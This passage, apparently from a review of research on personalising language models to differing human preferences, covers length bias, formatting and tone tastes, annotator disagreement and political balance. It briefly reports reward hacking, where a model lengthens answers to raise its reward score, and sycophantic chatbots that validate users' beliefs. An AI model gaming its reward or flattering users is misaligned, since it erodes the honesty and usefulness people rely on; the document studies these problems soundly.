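Other researchers have emphasised what preferences have in common. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain each of 18,319 choices from Arena. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, many of them near-synonyms. They had GPT-4o merge these into 230 categories, then kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the choices. Those 21 cover more than 89% of the 4,469 preferences. Clarity was the most common, appearing in 48% of choices, followed by thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness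 (15%).

They also showed 50 people some of the same pairs, told them which answer had won, and asked why it had won. The options included GPT-4o's explanation, several decoys and "other reason(s)". People selected GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time. The explanations are therefore plausible to outsiders, but nobody asked the original voters.

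Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences between individuals. Their data don't support this, because they didn't analyze which choices came from the same person. The 89% is a share of labels. It shows that a short vocabulary is enough to describe why people choose, but those people could still want opposite things. Thoroughness and conciseness are both on the list, so it covers Ana, who likes long answers, and Ben, who likes short ones, but it doesn't show how many people resemble either. Some categories are also very broad. Clarity alone includes 474 of the original labels, among them "situational awareness".

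In *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a forerunner of *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues similarly report that between five and ten concepts account for much of the predictable signal in each of six datasets. The conflict appears only when the lists for different datasets are compared. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that even within Arena, the weights depend on the topic. Humour hardly matters in conversations about computer science but matters a good deal in those about the arts.

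In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) based a model on such shifting weights. They chose 19 attributes in advance, of which nine concern style, such as verbosity, sarcasm and empathy, and ten are values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition and achievement. To teach small models to recognise each attribute, they had a large model rewrite Reddit comments to express it at different intensities without changing their meaning. Another model then learned how much weight to give each attribute when predicting which of two comments a community would upvote.

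The weights for 45 communities are mostly what a regular reader would expect. Verbosity counts most in AskHistorians, where long, well-researched answers are the norm, and least in NoStupidQuestions. Sarcasm counts most in MaliciousCompliance, and supportiveness counts most in a forum for people raised by narcissists. But a weight shows only that an attribute matters to the prediction, not whether the community likes it. Direct checks of what communities like give weak evidence, with a correlation of just 0.12 between verbosity and votes in AskHistorians. Using the 19 attributes raised average accuracy only from 83.7% to 84.9%, so the model's predictions rely mostly on other information about a community. Accuracy also fell to 69.3% on comments from a later period, so a community's preferences, or at least the clues that predict them, may not last long.

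Preferences in humour can overlap only partly between communities. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) reports on models that predict which of two jokes people find funnier. A model trained on Reddit got 83% right on Reddit but only 52% and 51% on two other humour datasets, which is close to guessing. Models trained on those two datasets got 72% and 61% right on Reddit. The audiences seem to share some tastes, but the model trained on Reddit seems to have mostly learned the ones they don't share. If their tastes were opposite, accuracy would have dropped well below 50%.

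### Different people, settings or answers

Arena and HH-RLHF differ in at least three ways: the people choosing, the setting in which they choose, and the answers they choose between. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one helpfulness dataset and tested them on another. A model that did well on its own dataset could do much worse on the other. But the prompts, answer styles and labelling rules had all changed together, so, as with Arena and HH-RLHF, the difference could not be traced to a single cause.

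The same preference can look different from one dataset to another because the answers being compared are different. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, replaced the annotators with a formula that gave one quarter of its weight to an answer's truthfulness and three quarters to how well it followed instructions. They trained reward models on the formula's choices between UltraFeedback answers. When the two qualities had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data, close to the 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, the model predicted 67.8% of choices on similar pairs. It predicted 59.7% on pairs from a set where the correlation was negative, although the formula was the same. The training data had too few pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better for the model to learn how much each quality counted.

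The opposite test keeps the answers fixed and changes the people. This is possible in MultiPref, where two experts and two non-experts judged each pair. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how far choices agree with traits such as verbosity, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement on every pair. The four sets of human judgments scored between 0.30 and 0.37 for verbosity and between 0.22 and 0.26 for structured formatting. On Arena, with different answers and a different setting, verbosity scored 0.16, so the gap between the datasets is about twice the largest gap between the groups of annotators. This suggests that replacing one group of annotators with another changes a dataset's overall preferences less than changing everything else does. These scores are averages, however, and individuals in MultiPref still disagreed often.

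The setting is a likely reason that datasets differ on refusals. An Arena visitor who asks for a sexual story wants the story, not a refusal. Annotators for the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF are asked which answer is more harmful, and the dataset counts the other one as preferred. The same person could dislike the refusal on Arena and mark the story as more harmful for HH-RLHF without any change in their values. The setting matters on Reddit too, because most people voting on a comment didn't ask the question and may enjoy a joke that is useless to the person who did.

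Settings are hard to separate from people because people largely choose their own settings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and also like such answers more than other users do. When people write their own prompts, it is hard to tell from the data whether an expert would still want jargon when asking about a holiday. To see how much this matters, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of HH-RLHF with artificial labels, in which every pair of responses is judged on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and told the reward models which standard applied. When the training data applied helpfulness only to ordinary requests and harmlessness only to provocative ones, accuracy on the swapped combinations was just below 55%. It improved as they added swapped examples.

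Some of the variation comes from the people, since Community Alignment's annotators have different preferences under the same instructions. But differences in settings and answers explain the reversals between datasets better than opposite tastes among the populations do. A proper test would give the same people the same answers under different instructions and assign the prompts at random.

### What mixing datasets does

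Developers routinely combine several preference datasets to train one model. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may then cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways, though they did not test this by training on a mixture. Pooled training hides Ana's and Ben's names from the model, but a prompt often shows which dataset it came from. A large enough model could therefore learn to joke when a prompt looks like a Reddit post and stay serious otherwise. A user who writes like a Reddit poster would then get jokes whether or not they wanted them.

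Reward models trained on different datasets have different strengths. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on one public dataset at a time. The one trained on 100,000 Arena votes scored 69.4 on a test of predicting human preferences but 52.2 on RewardBench 2, a broader test that includes safety. One trained on a mixture made for the OLMo 2 models scored 63.1 on the first test and 66.7 on RewardBench 2.

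Movva and colleagues traced part of Arena's weakness to particular votes. A reward model they trained on Arena chose the right answer to 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. They then reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and the other scores stayed about the same. The reversal also changed Arena's ranking of models, moving 16 of 30 by at least 50 Elo points. Reversing votes is drastic because it replaces people's choices with what the developer thinks they should have chosen. It seems defensible for harmful requests but not for a preference about jokes.

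Another remedy is to leave out conflicting examples. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, found explicit conflicts between the separate quality scores in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback's examples. They estimated how closely judgements of the different qualities agreed for each example. Training on only the 30% of examples with the most agreement gave better results than training on all of them. The selection also removes noisy examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from removing conflict. For personalisation, the discarded examples are the valuable ones, and Poddar and colleagues built UltraFeedback-P from such examples.

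### Personalising only some preferences

A third option is to keep the disagreements and learn who holds which view. Community Alignment identifies its annotators, and many of them judged enough conversations to be studied individually. Movva and colleagues gave each annotator a separate weight on each feature and assumed each feature's weights are normally distributed around their average, with standard deviation τ. A large τ means that annotators differ a lot on that feature.

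By this measure, people differ most over whether an answer uses paragraphs or lists. The average weight on paragraphs is −0.37, so most people prefer lists, but τ is 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. At the other extreme, people barely differ over whether an answer emphasises outdoor activities (τ = 0.07).

They then tested whether a few conversations are enough to learn an individual's preference for paragraphs. They fitted an average model on the annotators who had contributed least. For each of the other annotators, they started from this model and adjusted only the weight on paragraphs, using 1 to 16 of that person's conversations. With 16 conversations, AUC on the person's remaining conversations improved by up to 1.1%. When few conversations were available, choosing those whose answers differed most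 in format helped.

The gain is small, as expected when only one weight changes and most people have the same preference. Black-box methods, which adapt to a user without showing which tastes they have learned, may achieve larger gains. Movva and colleagues argue for their approach because it gives developers control. A developer can find out which features divide people, decide which are safe to personalise, and collect comparisons about only those. The model could then give a user paragraphs instead of bullet points but still treat politics the same way for everyone, which avoids the risk of echo chambers.

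Selective personalisation works only if we can tell the safe features from the others, and some of the most divisive ones are hard to classify. Sustainability has an average weight of −0.28 and a τ of 0.22, which implies that about 10% of annotators favour answers that emphasise it, and the weight varies with their politics and country. Such answers usually lose, perhaps because the emphasis is irrelevant, but people still differ in how much they mind. Another of the most divisive features is whether an answer gives practical suggestions or turns the question into an ethical or systemic critique. One user may dislike the critique because it is long-winded, and another because they disagree with it. Both would choose the practical answer, so the method would give the feature the same weight for both users.

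## How much do people differ over length, formatting and tone?

Movva and colleagues held length constant to study other features, but length is also a matter of taste. People often choose the longer of two answers, but this is an average across users. Longer answers could win 60% of comparisons because every user moderately prefers them, or because most users strongly prefer them and the rest want short answers. Personalising length makes sense only if people differ in the length they prefer.

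### Length bias as a training problem

Most research on length studies people's average preference and treats favoring longer answers as a fault. A reward model has a length bias if it gives longer answers higher scores even when the extra words add nothing. The bias arises because longer answers often contain more useful detail, so people choose them more often and the reward model learns that length predicts approval. During reinforcement learning, the language model can raise its score by writing longer answers, which is easier than writing better ones.

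*A Long Way to Go* (2023) was an early study of the link between reward model scores and answer length. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), Bu, Huo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between the two in an ordinary reward model. A language model trained on those scores wrote answers about a third longer than before.

To separate reward models' biases from people's own taste, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest much the same. For length, it padded a plain sentence about exercise with redundant phrases. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the team compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models. The reward models' choices differed from the majority's on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only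 about 15% of those for list formatting. Disagreement on the length pairs was substantial, falling between these rates. The reward models' higher scores for lists therefore seem to reflect what most people want.

These pairs test a taste for padding, however. Someone who dislikes redundant phrases may still want 600 words of detail.

### What a correction takes away

Developers can correct a length bias by subtracting a penalty for long answers, by balancing the training data, or by splitting the reward into length and quality parts and discarding the length part. Bu and colleagues tested the second and third methods. They sorted their test comparisons into two groups by the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. In the group they call length-sensitive, where people apparently chose the longer answer, the corrections raised the reward model's error rate from 19% to about 45%. In the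 other group, the error rate fell from 64% to about 38%.

Some of this change follows from how they formed the groups, since a model that stops favouring length will miss more of the cases in which the longer answer won. But overall accuracy also fell, from 62% to 59% with one method and 58% with the other, so the corrections had removed something that helped to predict people's choices. Bu and colleagues' own method adds a component that sets the weight given to length according to the prompt, which raised accuracy slightly, to 63%. But the weight is still the same for any two users who send the same prompt, even if one of them always wants a short answer.

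Correcting reward models' bias towards long answers can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems with three answers to each: a concise correct one, a correct one padded to about 477 words, and an incorrect one. An older model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, trained on data their developers had curated to remove the length bias, did so less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored the incorrect answer above the padded correct one.

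Penalising length may create a different fault. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted points in proportion to the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and fewer of them were correct on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty neither raised confidence nor reduced accuracy. Confidence and length both help a reward model to predict approval, so when longer answers no longer score higher, training can push the language model towards confidence. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

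Public leaderboards make similar adjustments. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced controls for length and Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) to Arena, which changed the ranking of models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also treats both as confounding factors. These controls are reasonable for a ranking meant to measure substance, but for a user who wants short answers, the length of the answers is part of what makes a model good.

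The conflict is clearest in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025), which trains a reward model on pairs of responses with similar content and different lengths, so that it learns to score content independently of length. Ana's and Ben's choices between these pairs would reveal the most about their tastes in length. A reward model trained only to remove the effect of length will learn to ignore that information.

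### A choice model with a spread of tastes

The most detailed estimate of how much people differ comes from Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They used English-language votes cast on Arena in the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025. They estimated their model on 115,396 comparisons and tested it on another 12,921.

They measured thirteen features of each answer:

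- its length, as the logarithm of the number of tokens
- counts of numbered lists, bulleted lists, headings and bold passages
- whether it contained a table, an emoji or a link
- how easy it was to read
- whether its tone was positive, whether it was negative, and whether it hedged assertively or tentatively

A language model also scored each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. Without that score, a preference for accurate answers would be mistaken for a preference for long ones whenever longer answers were also more accurate.

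The model extends the Bradley-Terry formula. For user i, prompt p and an answer with features x₁ to x₁₃, the value of the answer is

V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₃x₁₃ − w·L(s) + (terms for the language model that wrote it)

Here L(s) is the loss from having an accuracy score of s instead of 10, and w is how much the user cares about accuracy on this prompt. Each weight β has three parts:

βₖ = (average weight) + (shift due to the prompt) + νᵢₖ

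The last part, νᵢₖ, is how far user i departs from the average on feature k. Fradkin and colleagues assume these departures are normally distributed with mean zero. Their standard deviation is the spread of tastes, which Fradkin and colleagues estimate separately for each feature.

Arena's voters can pick A, pick B, declare a tie or call both answers bad. For a user with known tastes, the probability of picking A is

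P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B) + e^V(0))

where V(0) is the value of rejecting both. If the user doesn't reject both, this reduces to σ(V(A) − V(B)), as in Bradley-Terry. Nobody knows the voter's tastes, so the next step averages this probability over the whole range of tastes that the voter might have. A computer then adjusts the averages, spreads and other parameters, 200 in all, until the recorded votes are as probable as possible. A tie counts as half a vote for each answer.

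### How anonymous votes can reveal disagreement

Saravanan and colleagues proved that we can't tell from an even split on one pair whether people disagree with each other or individually waver. Fradkin and colleagues get further by using many different pairs and making assumptions about the shape of tastes and random noise.

Suppose everyone agrees that, tables aside, answer A is better than answer B by 1 unit of value. If neither answer has a table, A wins 73% of the time. Now suppose only A has a table, which adds 1 unit of value for half of the voters and subtracts 1 unit for the other half. The first half pick A 88% of the time and the second half 50%, so A wins 69% overall. The voters' preferences about tables average to zero, but their disagreement makes A's higher quality less predictive of votes. If quality predicts votes less well whenever only one answer has a table, voters probably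 differ in how much they like tables.

Fradkin and colleagues tested whether such traces are strong enough by generating artificial votes from their estimated model and refitting the model to those votes, repeating the process 100 times. The refitted estimates were within 5% of the true values for the large spreads but were often wrong for the small ones.

### From a spread to a share of people

The table gives the estimates for an average prompt. The last two columns follow from the first two.

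| Feature of the answer | Average weight | Spread | How often the average user picks the answer with more of it | Users with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, one standard deviation more | 0.39 | 0.30 | 60% | 9% |
| A table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 54% | 42% |
| An emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 52% | 46% |
| More bold text, by one standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.26 | 51% | 41% |
| Tentative hedging | −0.10 | 0.30 | 48% | 37% |
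| A link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 49% | 48% |

A user prefers shorter answers if their personal weight on length is below zero. The average weight is 0.39 / 0.30 = 1.3 standard deviations above zero, so if weights are normally distributed, 9.7% of users prefer shorter answers. Fradkin and colleagues report 9%, using unrounded figures. For tables, the average is only 0.16 / 0.78 = 0.21 standard deviations above zero, so under the same assumption 42% of users have a negative weight on tables.

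Most users like longer answers, though by very different amounts, while they are split over whether they like tables at all. One standard deviation of length is roughly a threefold difference, judging by the range of answers in the data. When two answers differ by that much, a user at the 10th percentile of preference for length is indifferent between them, and one at the 90th percentile picks the longer answer 68% of the time. For tables, users at the same two percentiles pick the answer that has one 30% and 76% of the time. Tables win 54% of the time overall, so giving them to everyone will annoy almost as many users as it pleases. Movva and colleagues found a milder split over paragraphs and lists, on which most people agreed but a large minority did not.

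The 42% estimate is more reliable than the 9% estimate. The method assumes a normal distribution, which has tails in both directions, so it always produces some share of people who prefer shorter answers, even if nobody does. The 9% is also sensitive to the estimated spread, which has a standard error of 0.05. The share would be about 6% with a spread of 0.25 and about 13% with a spread of 0.35.

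The formula also can't describe a user who always wants about 150 words, because a user with a positive weight is assumed to like 600 words better than 300 and 6,000 better than 600. The accuracy score excludes helpfulness by design, so part of the 0.39 may reflect longer answers being more complete. A user who wants completeness might be just as happy with a shorter answer that covered the same ground.

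### Tone

The evidence on tone is weaker. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that people hardly differ in how much they like a positive tone, with a spread of 0.05. But the standard error is 0.18, and in their artificial data a true spread of 0.05 was estimated as 0.19 on average, so people could still differ moderately.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends Arena's controls to tone by adding the number of emoji and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Arena acknowledges that positive answers may also tend to be better, so, as with length, the adjustment may remove differences in quality as well as style.

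Hedging is the aspect of tone on which reward models' bias is easiest to compare with people's taste. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers, the accuracy of reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. Arena's voters also dislike tentative answers on average, but only slightly, and the estimates above imply that more than a third prefer some hedging. A language model trained with such a reward model would probably learn to sound more certain than those voters want.

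Whether a feature counts as a bias or a taste often depends on the researcher's purpose. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text and exclamation marks among the biases to remove. But in Fradkin and colleagues' model, 59% of users like bold text and 41% don't.

### The person or the prompt

The same person may want three paragraphs on the causes of a war and one line on the boiling point of water. To account for this, Fradkin and colleagues give each prompt three scores, chosen to predict how winning answers differ from losing ones. On an average prompt, the weight on length is 0.39 and the longer answer wins 60% of the time. On a prompt one standard deviation above average on the second score, the weight is 0.65 and the longer answer wins 66% of the time. On a prompt one standard deviation below average, the weight is 0.13. If the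 spread between users is the same on both kinds of prompt, about a third of users would prefer the shorter answer on the low-scoring prompt and fewer than 2% on the high-scoring one.

If we treat the three scores as uncorrelated, the weight on length has a standard deviation of about 0.31 between prompts and 0.30 between users. For tables, the figures are about 0.26 and 0.78, and for emoji about 0.03 and 0.99. A system given only the prompt can therefore learn a good deal about how long an answer should be, but almost nothing about whether the user likes emoji.

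The importance of accuracy also varies by prompt and by person. When two answers are otherwise alike, the average user picks a fully accurate one over one scored 7 for accuracy only 57% of the time, which is less often than they pick an answer one standard deviation longer. In the model, 16% of users give accuracy no weight. That figure depends on a rule that the weight can't be negative, and some of it may come from errors by the language model that judged accuracy.

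### What knowing the user could be worth

Fradkin and colleagues then asked how much a platform could gain by using these tastes. They collected ten language models' answers to 4,916 prompts and drew 1,000 simulated users from the estimated distribution. The baseline always serves the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average value. A router, a program that picks one of the ten answers, replaces the Gemini answer when another looks better.

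A router that chooses a model based on the prompt and the average user's tastes beats the baseline in 54% of comparisons. One that also uses the individual's tastes wins 65%, and 69% of its gain in value comes from the information about the individual. It picks models with lower benchmark scores, 63 on average compared with 70 for the baseline, because users often value something that the benchmarks don't measure.

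Part of the improvement comes from having ten answers to choose from. When all ten answers came from Gemini instead of ten different models, the router personalized to the user still won 61% of the time. Generating ten answers to serve one also takes a lot of compute. A router that chooses a model before any answers are generated, using the prompt and 40 of the user's past choices, wins only 54% of the time.

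A real platform would have to learn the user's tastes first. In a simulation, the user chooses between two answers in each round, one from the model that currently seems best for them and one from another model picked at random. The platform updates its estimate of their tastes after every choice. After 10 choices, it has closed 29% of the gap in value between a router given only the prompt and one given the user's exact tastes. After 40, it has closed 58% and beats the baseline 60% of the time. The test is optimistic because the platform starts with the true distribution of tastes and the exact formula by which users choose.

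Steering a model with instructions in the prompt costs less than routing between models. Fradkin and colleagues turned the strongest tastes of each of 100 simulated users into at most four instructions, such as to keep the answer short or leave out emoji. Gemini's steered answers beat its ordinary ones 68% of the time when judged by the tastes of the user they were written for, but only 49% of the time when judged by the average user's tastes. When the platform had to learn the tastes from 40 choices, steering kept 63% of its gain. The best results came from choosing among steered and ordinary answers from six models, which beat the baseline 77% of the time.

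Links account for 42% of the gain from steering Gemini, and the formula gives working and broken links the same value. If the formula gave links no value, steering would beat the baseline 61% of the time and routing 64%.

### Predicted choices and lasting tastes

Fradkin and colleagues collected no votes on the routed or steered answers. Every win rate above is a prediction from the formula they had fitted to existing votes. If the formula misjudges what people like, the routers will follow its mistakes, and doing so will raise their predicted win rates. The formula predicts real votes only slightly better than a simpler one in which everyone has the same tastes and prompts don't affect them. The probability it gives the votes in the test set is about 1.6% higher, in relative terms.

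The study also estimates how much tastes vary across the population, but not what any particular voter likes. It treats every vote as if it came from a different person, so it can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's mood. This matters more for length than for tables. If half of the variance in the weight on length were momentary, the lasting spread would be about 0.21, and only about 3% of users would consistently prefer shorter answers. Under the same assumption, 39% would still hold the minority preference on tables.

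Repeated choices by the same people over a long period would settle the question, but public arenas often avoid collecting them. The French government's arena, which Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe in *compar:IA*, has gathered more than 250,000 votes. It requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers, which protects privacy but prevents researchers from following a voter's tastes over time.

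### A separate ranking for each user

An older release of Arena data identifies its voters. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked 20 language models separately for each of the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. It then measured how closely each user's ranking matched the overall one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

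The average correlation depended on how Gârbacea and colleagues calculated the rankings. It was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and adjust it after each vote. With the Bradley-Terry model it was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most people, and suggest that Bradley-Terry captures individual differences that Elo obscures.

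Noise explains at least part of the result. The average user submitted 59 prompts and saw each of the 20 models about six times. If a user likes a model as much as its rivals, six votes will typically put its win rate about 20 percentage points too high or too low. Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to this noise than Elo, because a model that happens to win all of its few votes gets an extremely high Bradley-Terry score, while each vote changes an Elo score only a little. Even 115 people with identical tastes would produce rankings that differed from the overall one. A better test would split each user's votes in half and check whether the two halves agreed with each other more than with other people's votes.

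Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' rankings of models from the topics and writing style of their prompts. For the Elo ratings, this reduced the error by 35% compared with predicting the average ranking for everyone. But the test covered only 18 users, and the team had chosen the predictor's design based on its results for those same users. Topics may also matter for a reason other than taste. A programmer and a novelist could rank models differently because the models differ in how well they write code and fiction.

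### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines why annotators disagreed on pairs of responses. It uses data from MultiPref and the individual judgments behind HelpSteer2, where annotators disagreed on 24% of pairs. The researchers identified ten causes from 100 disagreements in each dataset, and three of them then labelled 50 more from each. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

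| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer is | 38% | 44% |
| How it is formatted | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise it assumes | 10% | 10% |
| The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors, which some annotators may miss | 14% | 24% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
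| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, which fits Fradkin and colleagues' finding that people vary in how much they value it. For example, a prompt asking whether gold or silver makes a better gift had one answer of 356 words and another of 53. But the researchers inferred these causes from the text, without asking the annotators.

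Reward models' scores largely fail to reflect these disagreements. Standard reward models scored the two answers about as far apart when annotators were divided as when everyone agreed. GPT-style judges, language models that developers use in place of human evaluators, picked a winner on 74% of MultiPref's disputed pairs and 73% of those with high agreement.

The researchers therefore trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, with a wider range where opinions differed. They used AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well the model could tell disputed pairs from agreed ones. It scored 0.615 on MultiPref, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on majority votes scored 0.458. A developer can use such a model to predict that a 356-word answer will divide readers, but predicting which side a particular reader will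 take still requires information about that reader.

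## What is a political preference about an answer?

It is easy to see that a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer differ in length. Two answers to a political question usually differ in several respects at once, so it is harder to tell what a choice between them expresses. It may express any of four things:

- agreement with the position an answer takes
- a wish for balance, so that the answer presents more than one side fairly
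- a wish for engagement, so that the model deals with the question instead of declining it
- a dislike of partisan tone, whatever the position

Suppose Dana asks whether abortion should be legal and sees three answers. Answer A argues that it should be and calls the opposing view cruel. Answer B calmly gives each side a paragraph. Answer C is a polite refusal to discuss the subject.

| Dana's choice | Explanations that fit |
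|---|---|
| B over A | She thinks abortion should be illegal, and only B includes her view; she wants balance; she dislikes A's tone |
| B over C | She wants the model to engage; she wants balance; she likes seeing her own view included |
| A over C | She agrees with A; she wants the model to engage |
| A over B | She agrees with A; she wants a definite answer, whichever side it takes |

To narrow down the explanations, we would have to show Dana a polite version of A and an equally polite argument that abortion should be illegal. If she still chose B over both, the best explanation would be that she wants balance.

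An answer's tone is hard to separate from its position. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. Most could tell which kind they were talking to, but the researchers suggest that a respectful tone made some of the disagreement less obvious.

Researchers also differ on whether a balanced answer counts as a refusal. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, counts an answer that discusses a question without taking a position as a refusal, so B would be one. PRISM's participants seem to have distinguished the two, since they disliked both refusals and definite opinions.

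### Do people reward agreement or balance?

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang et al., 2026) asked 7,434 Americans to state their positions on political issues and rate model answers. The study covered 20 issues with ten prompts on each, mostly adapted from Reddit posts and ranging from neutral to heated. Five leading models gave their ordinary answers to every prompt. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. The researchers kept the answers to about 150 words and removed formatting so that headings and bold text would not affect the ratings.

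Each participant saw one answer on each of four issues and rated their approval of it on a five-point scale, which the team converted to scores from 0 to 1. The table shows the average approval from people on each side of the issue.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
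| GPT's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |

People rewarded agreement, but they rewarded balance almost as much. On either side, approval was 0.27 higher for an answer that argued for a person's view than for one that argued against it, and 0.21 higher for a balanced answer. Most of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a dislike of hearing only the other side.

There are exceptions to these averages. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for an answer on their side, and on cutting police funding, liberals' approval was 14% lower. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying there were no two sides to consider.

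People in the study also rated answers rather than choosing between two on the same issue, so we can't tell how often they would choose the one that agrees with them. The gap of 0.06 between a balanced answer and one on the person's own side is only a quarter of a step on the five-point scale. But if nearly everyone had the same slight preference, the agreeing answer would win most direct comparisons.

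Participants also explained their ratings, and a language model sorted the explanations by reason. The next table shows how often participants gave four of these reasons when they liked an answer. One explanation could contain several reasons.

| Reason for liking the answer | Ordinary | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| It agrees with me | 24% | 36% | 10% |
| It presents both sides | 29% | 14% | 66% |
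| It engages with a controversial topic | 16% | 24% | 16% |
| Its tone is respectful and neutral | 75% | 78% | 88% |

All four meanings of a political preference appear here, and tone is the most common even for one-sided answers. The labelling is rough. Of the few people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, the language model labelled 45% as complaining that it was one-sided. Some of these labels are probably errors, but Stray and colleagues also cite the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

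Another large experiment suggests that people like neutrality. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and judged their slant. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. According to Stanford GSB, they agreed on this for 18 of the 30 questions. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and made users more satisfied.

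Agreement seems to matter more when people choose a chatbot than when they rate an answer. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on four political topics, in which 3,285 people consistently preferred chatbots that validated their beliefs to chatbots that challenged them. However, this comparison was between agreement and opposition, and the ratings above suggest that a balanced chatbot might have done nearly as well as the agreeable one.

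There is a little evidence on how people choose between chatbots that agree with them and neutral ones. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites preliminary work suggesting that Republicans on X tend to pick Grok, a chatbot configured to give conservative answers, over the more neutral Perplexity for fact-checking. These choices may reflect trust in a particular chatbot as much as a wish for agreement. In the paper's own experiments, 705 Americans questioned left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots about political headlines. Checks by a chatbot from the opposing side still raised people's trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones.

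### Predicting opinions from a questionnaire

A developer could ask people for their political opinions directly instead of inferring them from ambiguous choices between answers. Researchers have long used opinion surveys to study language models. OpinionQA, which draws on Pew Research Center polls of Americans, lets them compare a model's answers with those of groups such as Democrats and Republicans. GlobalOpinionQA allows the same comparison with countries, using Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs about subjects such as religion, politics and family. To personalise a model, however, a developer needs to use one person's past answers to predict their answers to other questions.

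*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) does this with two neural networks, which together make up its "value model". The first, a small network called the encoder, takes the statements a person has agreed with and turns them into a user vector, a short list of numbers (here 32) that represents one person's tastes inside a model. The encoder also estimates how uncertain each number is. The second network uses the vector to score the possible answers to a new question, then converts the scores into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula.

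The value model can predict opinions but can't write answers, so another network turns the user vector into a steering vector, a set of adjustments that the system adds to the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The language model's parameters stay the same for every user.

Xu and colleagues tested VISTA on three datasets. In Food2D, simulated users choose between suggested dishes according to how much they like spicy and vegetarian food, with enough randomness that even a perfect method would predict only 66% of choices correctly. From the World Values Survey, they used 5,652 respondents in the US and UK, who each answered about 130 questions. PrimeX contains 858 Americans' opinions on medicine, science and risk, along with their answers to 18 questions about general beliefs, such as whether the world is a safe place. For PrimeX, they used an encoder trained on the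 World Values Survey and gave it only those 18 answers.

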